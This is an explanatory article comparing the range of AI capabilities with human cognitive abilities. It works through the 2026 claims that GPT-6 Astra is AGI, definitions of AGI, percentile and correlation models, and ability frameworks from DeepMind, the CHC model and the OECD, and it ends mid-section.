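# Comparing the Range of AI Capabilities with the Range of Human Cognitive Abilities

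## What is being compared, and why the answers conflict

Comparing AI with human cognition means asking how much of what human minds can do, from remembering a face to proving a theorem, AI systems can also do, and how well they do it compared with people. In the best-known version, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes the "imitation game" if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out how to measure what people can do and how much they differ. Neither the test nor these measurements have settled the question. In the autumn of 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether the same AI system had matched human intelligence, while one of their colleagues held that machines had done so by 2023.

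OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive abilities. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification, "AGI has arrived." Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips it used to train Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) emphasizes this sale but acknowledges that it does not make Huang's claim false.

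The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that neither man named a definition or a test, and quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web, however, reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. Even if he did, his claim would still be imprecise, because that wording doesn't specify which abilities or which humans to compare. His other remarks that week suggest that he had no firm definition in mind. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) cites a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he says OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise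 as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that Huang's September post does not include this definition. Creating such a company is an odd measure of human-level intelligence, because almost all people fail it. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by a different standard, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding".

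The AGI Society, a researchers' association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra's published results with tests of general intelligence proposed over the decades. Some of the results are remarkable, such as the 97.6% that OpenAI reports on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which has a model operate a computer. OpenAI also reports 41.4% on AutomationBench. But many of the older proposals test very different abilities. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an ordinary house, find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, and brew a cup. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs that people get paid for. For Turing's imitation game, and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to originate something that its designers cannot explain, the AGI Society had evidence only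 from earlier GPT models. On other proposed dimensions, it found no direct evaluation of Astra. This doesn't show that Astra would fail those tests, but it does mean that the evidence for "AGI has arrived" covers only some of the proposed abilities, mostly those that a model can exercise through a screen.

There was also some confusion about whose achievements counted. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. On 10 September the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. The AGI Society observes that one AI system cannot necessarily do everything that several can do between them. The same is true of people, and it is just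 as easy to mistake a group's abilities for an individual's.

### Breadth and people

Someone who says that AI has matched human intelligence is usually conflating two comparisons. The first is how many of the things a human mind can do the system can also do. The second is how many people the system equals, and which ones. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. A pocket calculator is far better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else, whereas the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task. Musser uses both examples in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* to argue that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, and that recent talk of AGI treats them as one.

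Which of two AI systems covers more of human cognition can depend on the human level used for comparison. Coverage here means the share of a stated list of human abilities on which a system reaches a stated human level. Suppose the list has ten abilities. System A does better than 99 of every 100 people on nine of them, but better than only 5 of every 100 on the tenth, which might be learning a new skill over several weeks. System B does better than 60 of every 100 people on all ten. At the level of a typical person, A's coverage is 90% and B's is 100%. At the level of someone in the top tenth, A's coverage is still 90%, but B's is zero. Two people could therefore report these results honestly and disagree about which system covers more.

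Like A, present AI systems are far above people in some areas and below them in others, which researchers call an uneven or "jagged" profile. How much one weakness matters is partly an empirical question. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) sort human cognition into ten broad areas. They hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in even one area will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is plausible, but it depends on how much the system's strengths can compensate.

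A single test can also confuse the range of tasks a system can do with the people it is being compared to. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten tasks and proposed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of a system's generality, the "G" in AGI. Roytburg presents the tasks, which include laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, as things a well-educated adult can do. Nearly every adult can do the first, but hardly any can do the second. A machine would lose one point for failing either, even though failing the first would put it behind almost everyone and failing the second would leave it level with most people.

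### The words the comparison needs

A cognitive ability is something a mind can do, such as keeping a shopping list in memory or seeing from a friend's face that a joke has gone wrong. A capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions, which may be more than it usually does. For example, the economist Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he spent the time "babysitting it for three hours". The model therefore had the capability to move playlists under supervision. Whether it could have moved them alone is a separate claim, and the supervision it needed is, if anything, evidence against it.

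A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. An everyday example is a school spelling test of fifty words, with one mark for each. A human baseline is the measured performance of a sample of people on the same test the machine takes, such as the marks of thirty pupils on the spelling test. Burnell and colleagues say that people and machines should get the same instructions, answer format and access to outside tools. They also criticise earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI for lacking robust comparisons with people. Some benchmarks do have a human baseline, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* plots the number of actions the model took against the human figure.

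The thirty pupils matter because they represent a larger group, perhaps all the ten-year-olds in a town. That group is the reference population, the people whose performance the system has to match. It often goes unstated. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who launched the AGI movement, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. The reference population in his comparison is one rather unusual man, Goertzel himself.

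A percentile is the percentage of the reference population that scores below a given result. On a growth chart, for example, a child at the 90th percentile for height is taller than 90 of every 100 children of the same age. The same score can fall at different percentiles in different reference populations. Spelling forty words out of fifty correctly might put someone at the 85th percentile among ten-year-olds and at the 5th among newspaper editors. A percentile is also different from a percentage of right answers, although headlines about AI encourage readers to confuse the two. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is not enough to work out how many people would have done worse.

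A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can only play chess. A program would at least be a candidate for AGI if it could do all of a new colleague's office work for a week, including learning an odd local filing system and noticing that a meeting had become tense.

### Where "AGI" came from, and how its meanings split

Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in essentially any part of an operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Few people noticed, and in 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested the term as the title for a book that Goertzel was preparing. The book, published in 2007, used it for systems that have a reasonable degree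 of self-understanding and self-control, solve varied problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve kinds of problem that were unknown to them when they were built. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, quote both definitions. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, adds that the book's contributors had first tried "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence", and that around 2005 a stranger joined their online discussion and said he had used the phrase eight years before, which they checked and found to be true.

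Of the two early definitions, Gubrud's is mainly about doing tasks, while the book's emphasizes learning them. A system that had absorbed the answers to every exam ever set might go a long way towards meeting Gubrud's definition without getting any closer to the book's. The same disagreement appears in the arguments of 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI came with language models, because there is no fixed limit to the kinds of task that people can give a system once it has mastered language. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies in effect that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first; it would have read far less than people have and would learn better than they do. Going by what Musser reports, the two men could agree on every test score and still disagree about which abilities should count as AGI.

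Researchers also disagree about which tasks should count. Some would like a measure of intelligence that does not depend on humans. The purest such measure, universal intelligence, is based on success across all computable environments, meaning every situation that a computer program could in principle generate. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test in that spirit, with automatically generated environments meant to suit agents of any level and speed. On such a scale, as Goertzel says, "The human level is an arbitrary point." Burnell and colleagues instead use human abilities as the reference point, partly because a system that had all of them would be a historic and philosophical milestone, and partly because of what people could use it for. Anyone asking how much of the human range AI covers needs this narrower, human-based standard, because failure in some bizarre artificial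 world would count against a machine's universal intelligence even though most people would presumably fail there too.

Companies and researchers have since added other measures. The Huxiu essay lists four: economic value for OpenAI; efficiency of learning for François Chollet, who created the ARC tests; a profile across cognitive abilities for Google DeepMind; and the acceleration of research for Anthropic. One system could satisfy all four, so the essay's description of them as incompatible is perhaps too strong. But a system can easily satisfy one and miss another, so whether it counts as AGI depends on whose definition is used.

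### The steps of a sound comparison

Burnell and colleagues divide the measurement into three stages: test the system on a broad set of cognitive tasks, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and plot where the system falls in the human distribution for each area of cognition. They first had to make several decisions, including which areas to test and which people to sample. They chose ten areas and adults with at least an upper secondary education. Other researchers could reasonably choose differently and get a different answer about the same system.

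It helps to make these choices before the scores come in. For decades, Musser recalls, the field responded to each advance, such as programs that won at chess and Go, by redrawing the boundary so as to keep machines and people apart, and now the leading AI companies are trying to collapse it. A comparison with its terms already on paper is harder to bend in either direction. The steps, in the order in which someone would make the comparison or check another person's, are these:

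1. State the claim in full, with the abilities, the people, the share of those people and the test conditions. "AGI has arrived" contains none of the four.
2. List the abilities, starting from what human minds do and not from what existing benchmarks happen to test.
3. Choose the people. Ten-year-olds, all adults and trained professionals set very different standards.
4. Choose the point on the human range that the system has to reach, for instance the 50th percentile or the 99th.
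5. Test people and machines on equal terms, with the same tasks, instructions and tools, and with problems whose answers the machine has not already seen.
6. Read the result ability by ability, with the uncertainty attached, before adding anything up. An AI system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task, so a single run may mislead.

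## Stating the claim: which abilities, which people, what share and what conditions

The claim "AI can do only part of what most people can do" is harder to check than it looks because it leaves four things unspecified. The first is which abilities count, since a list of school subjects would give a different answer from a list that also included comforting a child. The second is which people count, who might be all living adults or only those with a degree. The share is also vague, since "most" covers everything from 51% to 99%, and "can" does not specify the conditions.

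Missing conditions are easy to overlook because a claim that someone "can" do something sounds complete without them. Most adults can multiply 47 by 86 with a pencil, but far fewer can do it in their heads. Speed matters too. Two systems may both be able to book a flight, but as Burnell and colleagues point out, one that needs six hours is probably far less useful than one that takes a minute.

### What "humans can" leaves out

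The claim "humans can reason" gives no share of people at all. Linguists call such a sentence a generic, which describes a kind of thing without specifying how many of its members the description fits. A generic can be true despite many exceptions. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, although drakes and ducklings don't lay them. "Humans can reason" is true in the same way, so someone who agrees with it has not agreed to any number. But when a writer puts it next to a test result, as in "humans can reason, but this model failed 30% of the reasoning problems", many readers will assume that people would have failed none of them.

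The same assumption can get into a chart. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) plots human and AI scores on several benchmarks. The human score of 92% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, is a reported result. The human scores of 100% on a set of office tasks and a set of household tasks for robots are assumptions, based on the designers' intention that these be things people routinely do. Perhaps 99 people in 100 could do the office tasks, or only 70 if the software were new to them. ARC-AGI-3's makers describe its puzzles as solvable by humans, which also leaves open what share of people can solve them.

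*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human" is useless as a comparison class, because people differ in upbringing, schooling and tools, and there is no standard set of tasks or agreed way to add abilities up. It concludes that "human-level intelligence" is "a sociological comparison" and cannot define anything. This objection is fair against the bare phrase but much weaker against a claim that supplies the missing details. For example, a comparison with Norwegian nurses in their thirties, on ten named tests with an hour for each, is definite even though it is sociological.

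"Humans can" may also refer to some people, a typical person, or humanity as a whole. Some people can prove a new theorem, a typical person can follow a joke, and humanity together can build an airliner. A system that cannot build an airliner has failed at something no individual can do either.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) covers abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, and explicitly not the combined knowledge and skills of all such people. That is sensible, but "frequently" doesn't specify what share of them must have an ability. And even if each ability on the list is common among well-educated people, hardly any of them may have every one, so the standard could still be a superhuman combination of ordinary abilities.

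### Five readings of one sentence

Even if someone specifies the adults of one country, a list of everyday tasks and tests of ten abilities, the original sentence can mean at least five things.

1. There is a task on the list, say following a recipe, that most adults can do and the system cannot. The claim fails if the system can do every task that most adults can do.
2. The system can do fewer than half of the tasks that most adults can do. This is a much bolder claim, and it fails as soon as the system manages half.
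3. On at least one of the ten tests, most adults score higher than the system. A system at or above the median, the middle score, on all ten would refute this.
4. Most adults score higher than the system on at least one of the ten tests, though not necessarily the same one. To refute this, a researcher would have to find that at least half of adults score no higher than the system on anything.
5. Without supervision, the system cannot do everything that most adults do by themselves. Only unsupervised success counts against this, so Halperin's playlists, which needed three hours of babysitting, would not.

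The claim that there is at least one task AI cannot do is almost impossible to refute, because a single failure makes it true. For the same reason, it is not very useful, since it would be true even of a system that could do 999 out of 1,000 everyday tasks.

The two claims about test scores also need different evidence. A researcher can find out whether most adults outscore the system on a particular test by giving each test to a different group of people. But finding out whether most adults outscore it on at least one of the ten tests requires the same people to take all ten. Collections of benchmark results usually lack such data. In the chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, for example, the human score on difficult medical cases comes from generalist physicians and the one on graduate-level science comes from experts in the sciences, so the chart can't show how many people the system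 beats on every test.

### Each ability, or each person

"On some ability, most adults do better" and "most adults do better on some ability" use the same words in a different order. Logicians call words such as "every", "some" and "most" quantifiers, and changing their order can change what would make a sentence true.

A system can beat most people on each ability without beating most people on every ability. Suppose Ana has a better memory than the system, Bo is better at mental arithmetic, and Chi is better at reading faces, but each of them loses to the system on the other two abilities. The system then beats two of the three people on each ability, but it beats nobody on all three. However, if most people lose to the system on every ability, then it must beat most people on each one.

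The possible gap between the share of people a system beats on each ability and the share it beats on all of them depends on how good the system is. Suppose it beats 90% of people on each of ten abilities. The remaining 10% could be different people for each ability, in which case the system would beat nobody on all ten. If it beats 99% on each ability, at most 10% of people can avoid being beaten on one or more of them, so it beats at least 90% on all ten, however abilities are distributed among people.

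### A model with ten abilities

Between these extremes, the answer depends on whether people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. In a simple model that gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, people's scores on each of ten abilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the system scores exactly at the median on each.

If the ten abilities are independent, meaning that one doesn't predict another, a person has a 1 in 2 chance of scoring below the system on each. The chance of scoring below it on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. So although the system outperforms half the population on each ability, it outperforms only about 0.1% of people on all ten.

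Now suppose every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. A correlation is 0 when two scores have no straight-line relationship, and 1 when they lie exactly on a rising straight line. The model produces a correlation of 0.5 if each person is given eleven independent numbers drawn from the same bell curve, centred on zero. One is a general number, G, which contributes to every ability, and the other ten, S₁ to S₁₀, contribute to one ability each. The score on the first ability is (G + S₁)/√2, and so on for the others. Any two scores correlate at 0.5 because they share G, which makes up half of the variance of each.

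The median score is zero, so a person is below the median on the first ability when G + S₁ is negative, that is, when S₁ is smaller than −G. They are below the median on all ten abilities when −G is larger than every one of the ten special numbers. Because the bell curve is symmetrical around zero, −G is also a draw from it. The eleven numbers are therefore independent draws from one distribution, and each is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that −G is the largest is exactly 1 in 11.

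So about 9% of people lose to the median system on everything, and about 91% beat it on at least one ability. The same argument, applied to each person's smallest score instead of their largest, shows that only about 9% of people are above the median on all ten. A system that is slightly better than average at everything therefore has a very unusual profile, even though its individual scores are unremarkable. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten of their faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but in the model such a system matches only about one person in eleven on all ten.

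The table gives the share of people whom the system outperforms on all ten abilities, for three levels of the system and three correlations.

| Correlation between abilities | System at the 50th percentile on each | System at the 90th percentile on each | System at the 99th percentile on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 50% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 60% | 93% |

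The correlation matters a great deal at the 90th percentile but hardly at all at the 99th. Even on the most favourable row, if a system beats 90% of people at each ability, 40% of people can still beat it at one or more of them.

### How strongly human abilities go together

Human cognitive abilities are correlated. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies. The tests correlated positively in every study, and a general component accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance. For ten equally correlated tests, a 40% share means a correlation of about one third between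 any two.

Other estimates are higher. *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (Bryan and Mayer, 2020) pooled 60 articles and found an average correlation between 0.52 and 0.66 among broad abilities, such as quantitative and spatial reasoning. These figures allow for measurement error, as the *Broad Intelligences Technical Supplement* (2020) explains. Test scores vary even when the same person retakes the same test. *A massive dataset of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based cognitive assessment* (Jaffe, Kaluszka and colleagues, 2022) cites a check in which some 35,000 people took the same set of tests twice, about 80 days apart, and their two overall scores correlated at 0.83. This measurement error makes correlations between raw scores lower than those between the underlying abilities. The lower figures are therefore suited to estimating how many people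 would score below an AI system on a given occasion, and the higher ones to estimating how many have less of the ability.

No single figure fits every list of abilities, though. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021), a later analysis of 87 studies, separated reasoning about people, including their emotions and personalities, from reasoning about things such as numbers and shapes. After correction for measurement error, the thing-centered abilities correlated with each other at 0.74, the people-centered abilities correlated with each other at 0.43, and the correlation between the two groups was 0.29. If the model uses ten abilities that correlate at 0.74, the median system beats about 19% of people on all ten, instead of 9%. A list made up of mathematics, logic and spatial puzzles will therefore make the system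 look better in a person-by-person comparison than a list that adequately covers social understanding.

The ability to recognise faces may be nearly independent of other cognitive abilities. Wilmer, Germine and Nakayama (2014), in *Face recognition*, report an average correlation with IQ of 0.01, although different face tests correlated well with one another. *Face perception across the adult lifespan* reports a correlation of 0.42 with general intelligence in a sample aged 18 to 88, but both abilities decline with age, and the standard formula for holding age constant reduces the figure to about 0.17. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* calls the research "limited and inconsistent", partly because so many samples consist of university students. In the model, the median system beats 1 person in 11 on everything when all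 ten abilities correlate at 0.5, but only 1 in 20 when one of the ten is uncorrelated with the rest.

Test-makers may also have exaggerated the positive manifold by throwing out tests that did not fit it. The Wechsler Memory Scale gained a face test in 1997, but critics complained that it did not fit with the other subtests, and the next edition left it out. Wilmer and colleagues think many other specific abilities could have been lost this way. *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention* describes a set of tasks in which fewer than half of the correlations reached even 0.1. The researchers picked some of these tasks because they were unlikely to depend much on general reasoning. Still, for the kinds of ability that usually appear on these lists, a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 is a reasonable guess, rather than independence.

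Real test results are close to the model's predictions. In *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery*, 62.4% of children and adolescents scored in the bottom quarter for their age on at least one of five tests. The model predicts 76% if the tests are independent, 64% at a correlation of 0.3 and 57% at 0.5. It is less accurate for very low scores. About 16% scored in the bottom twentieth on at least one test, while the model predicts nearly 19% at a correlation of 0.35.

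High scores are just as scattered. *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults* reports scores on tests of fluid ability, which involves active mental work such as reasoning and quick processing rather than stored knowledge. Among adults with twelve years of education, 19.5% reached the 95th percentile for their age on at least one test, compared with 29.1% of those with sixteen years or more. If a system scored just below the 95th percentile on every test, about one in five adults with twelve years of education would still outscore it on at least one. In *Both sides of the bell curve*, 86% of 165 older adults had at least one of twelve scores in the top quarter, even though 97 of the 165 were cognitively impaired. That sample was unusual, since the researchers classed 90% of it as high-functioning, but the result still makes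 it hard to think of people as simply above or below a machine.

### The average man who wasn't there

The US Air Force had already met this problem with body measurements. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) searched the records of 4,063 flying personnel for the average man that engineers liked to design for. He chose ten measurements that matter for clothing. He counted a man as average on a measurement if it was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which covers roughly the middle 25 to 30% of the group.

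Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of the 302 also had average sleeve length. After five measurements 28 men remained, and two remained after nine. Neither was average in the tenth, crotch length. Daniels then checked 100 measurements of one of these two men. Only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population, while 29 were below it and 9 above.

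Body measurements correlate, as mental abilities do. If his measurements had been independent, the share of men who were average on each one implies that about 6 men would have been average on the first five, and about one in 350,000 on all ten. Because the measurements correlate, 28 men were average on the first five, but none of the thousands in his sample was average on all ten. That zero can't serve as an estimate for mental abilities, because a person is much less likely to be close to the middle on ten things than below the middle on all ten. But it does refute the idea that the typical human is a person one could find and test.

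Daniels pointed out that a doorway built to the height of the average man would make about half of the men stoop, while one of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95% of them through upright. The designer has to choose what share of people to accommodate and state it.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the share of people into the scale used to measure AI. It defines the difficulty of a question as L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is a base estimated for each kind of ability. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The weak point is the estimate of p, because nobody has tested the world's population. Romero and colleagues start from the results of particular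 groups, such as the pupils who sat the international PISA school tests, and have a language model estimate how everyone else would have done. Each scale also covers only one ability, so the scales don't show how many people have the whole profile of abilities.

A claim that fills the four blanks, and also settles the order of the quantifiers, can follow this pattern:

> Under [conditions], [named system] does at least as well as [share] of [people] on [each ability separately, or all of them at once] in [list of abilities].

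With invented details, the favourable version might be: "Working alone, with a web browser, one attempt and one hour per test, system S does at least as well as 50% of adults in Spain aged 18 to 70 on each of these ten abilities, taken separately." Someone who believes that AI can do only part of what most people can do could then deny this by claiming that, under the same conditions, system S does worse than more than half of these adults on at least one of the ten abilities.

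## Choosing the list of human abilities

Anyone who says that AI covers part of human cognition needs a list of the whole. Listing everything people do would take far too long, since a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, according to *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Researchers who compare AI with people therefore usually list abilities, such as memory and reasoning, because there are few enough of them to test. Human abilities also change little from year to year, so the list can stay the same while AI systems improve. But researchers can't observe abilities directly, as they can tasks, so they have to infer which abilities exist.

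### Where the lists come from

One method is factor analysis, which infers abilities from the correlations between test scores. Suppose 1,000 adults take two verbal tests, on vocabulary and general knowledge, and two spatial tests, on mentally rotating shapes and folding paper. The two tests of each kind correlate at 0.7, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.3. A psychologist can explain this pattern with two hidden abilities, one verbal and one spatial. If all four tests are equally good measures, the correlation between the two abilities is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With more tests, the same method finds more abilities, and the correlations between them may suggest an even more general ability.

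The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, brings together about a century of factor analyses. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top. Below it are broad abilities such as memory and processing speed, and below those are dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering which face goes with which name. Fourati (2025) says in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted the model over the past three decades. The model can miss abilities, because factor analysis can't find one that nobody has tested, and test-makers have sometimes thrown out tests that didn't fit, as they did with the Wechsler face test.

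Experiments can reveal abilities without relying on differences between people. For example, people trying to remember words forget more of them if they have to keep saying "the, the, the" aloud, but this harms their memory for a pattern of squares much less. This suggests that people hold words and images in mind in partly separate ways. Brain injuries provide similar evidence. Some patients with amnesia get better at a new skill every day without remembering practising it, so learning a skill must be at least partly separate from learning facts.

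A panel of experts can also decide what belongs on the list. This is useful for areas with few good tests, such as social interaction, but a different panel might produce a different list.

### Ten domains and a single score

*A Definition of AGI* bases its list on the CHC model. Its 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the model. They divide cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a system's total score is a percentage.

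| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
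| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain has separately scored parts. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 earned both points for deduction, both for theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), and the single point for planning. It earned only two of the four points for induction (discovering a rule from examples) and missed the point for adaptation, which tests whether it can work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

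The grader judges whether the system can do each specified task. A high score on an existing dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient, which makes it harder for a company to gain points by training on the dataset. This also means two graders can reach different totals. The paper accepts this and invites people to make their own estimates and decide whether another grader's judgement is reasonable.

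The 57% is a share of points, so it doesn't measure how many people GPT-5 outperforms. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier attempts, including this framework, on that point. A score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension, a much higher standard than having a degree.

GPT-5's most striking result is its score of zero on all three parts of the long-term memory storage domain. The tests check whether a system can learn something and use it later, such as the name of someone it met yesterday or an accounting format it learned that week. *A Definition of AGI* compares this result to amnesia, because the user has to explain the context again in every interaction. Developers can partly compensate with a long context window, which lets a model take in more text at once, but the paper argues that this fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated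 context.

In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score for GPT-5, a model from 2025, so it is a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra.

### Ten faculties and a profile

Burnell and colleagues based their list on a wider range of evidence, including experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind. They call the ten items faculties. Eight are basic:

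- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text, movements and other outputs
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting an impulse and switching between ways of thinking

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they use several of the basic faculties together.

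These headings cover some abilities that are easy to overlook. Memory, for instance, includes remembering to buy milk when you get to the shop. It also includes forgetting, because a mind that can't discard outdated information has trouble finding what it needs.

The first of Burnell and colleagues' three stages is to test the system on tasks it has not seen before, each targeting a particular ability. An independent third party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and include some that are easy for people but hard for AI systems.

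Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile that could result from comparing a system with people. A system below the human median on at least one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many. The most demanding profile is at the 99th percentile on all ten. Even then, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample of people is likely to capture the full range of human ability. They illustrate the profiles with invented systems, so the paper has no figure equivalent to the 57%.

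One reason is a shortage of tests. Good benchmarks exist for problem solving and some kinds of perception, but many of these are public, so models may have trained on them. There are also large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, launched a contest to fill the gaps in those four areas and in executive functions. Burnell and colleagues asked entrants to design tests and try them on leading models, and announced $200,000 in prizes, with a closing date of 16 April and results due on 1 June. New tests would help with the first stage, but a profile also needs scores from a representative sample of people.

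### Nine scales, including movement

The OECD relied more on expert judgement. It published a beta (trial) version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work with over 50 experts. Three of its nine scales concern the physical world: vision, manipulation (handling physical objects) and robotic intelligence (acting independently in a natural environment). The other six cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition together with critical thinking, and a combination of knowledge, learning and memory.

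Each scale has five levels. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. On the social interaction scale, a system at level 1 can detect that someone is present. A system at level 3 can take turns with others at a road junction, and one at level 4 can attract a waiter's attention or decide when to interrupt a group.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* explains that the experts rated the most advanced AI of November 2024. They put four abilities at level 3 (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and the other five at level 2. The levels only put abilities in order, and nobody has shown that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The average of the nine ratings, 2.4 out of 5, therefore doesn't show that AI had about half of human ability.

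The ratings also combine the achievements of different systems, as do the claims about Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model. Creativity reached level 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that found surprising strategies in board games, while the experts considered language models typical of level 2. The level 2 rating for problem solving came from specialised software for jobs such as planning deliveries. Combining achievements in this way is reasonable for tracking the field but misleading as a profile of a single system.

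Level 5 is also a strange definition of human ability. On the OECD scale for social interaction, it requires "unlimited" social memory, and on the language scale, it requires the ability to learn any language quickly from little data. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, but no person could meet either of these requirements as they stand. The OECD acknowledges that the scales are inconsistent about whether they compare AI with average people or experts.

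The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. In February, however, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) still used the ratings from late 2024. By June, the project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, described a new measure that compares the indicators with the requirements of occupations, but it showed no revised ratings. The 2024 ratings are out of date, particularly the level 2 for problem solving, because they predate all but the earliest "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

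### One system, three coverage figures

A hypothetical system can illustrate how much the choice of list matters. It matches a typical adult, except that it retains nothing new from one day to the next, is bad at noticing when its own answers are wrong, and has no body. For simplicity, it scores 20 out of 100 on every listed ability that one of these weaknesses heavily affects, and 100 on everything else.

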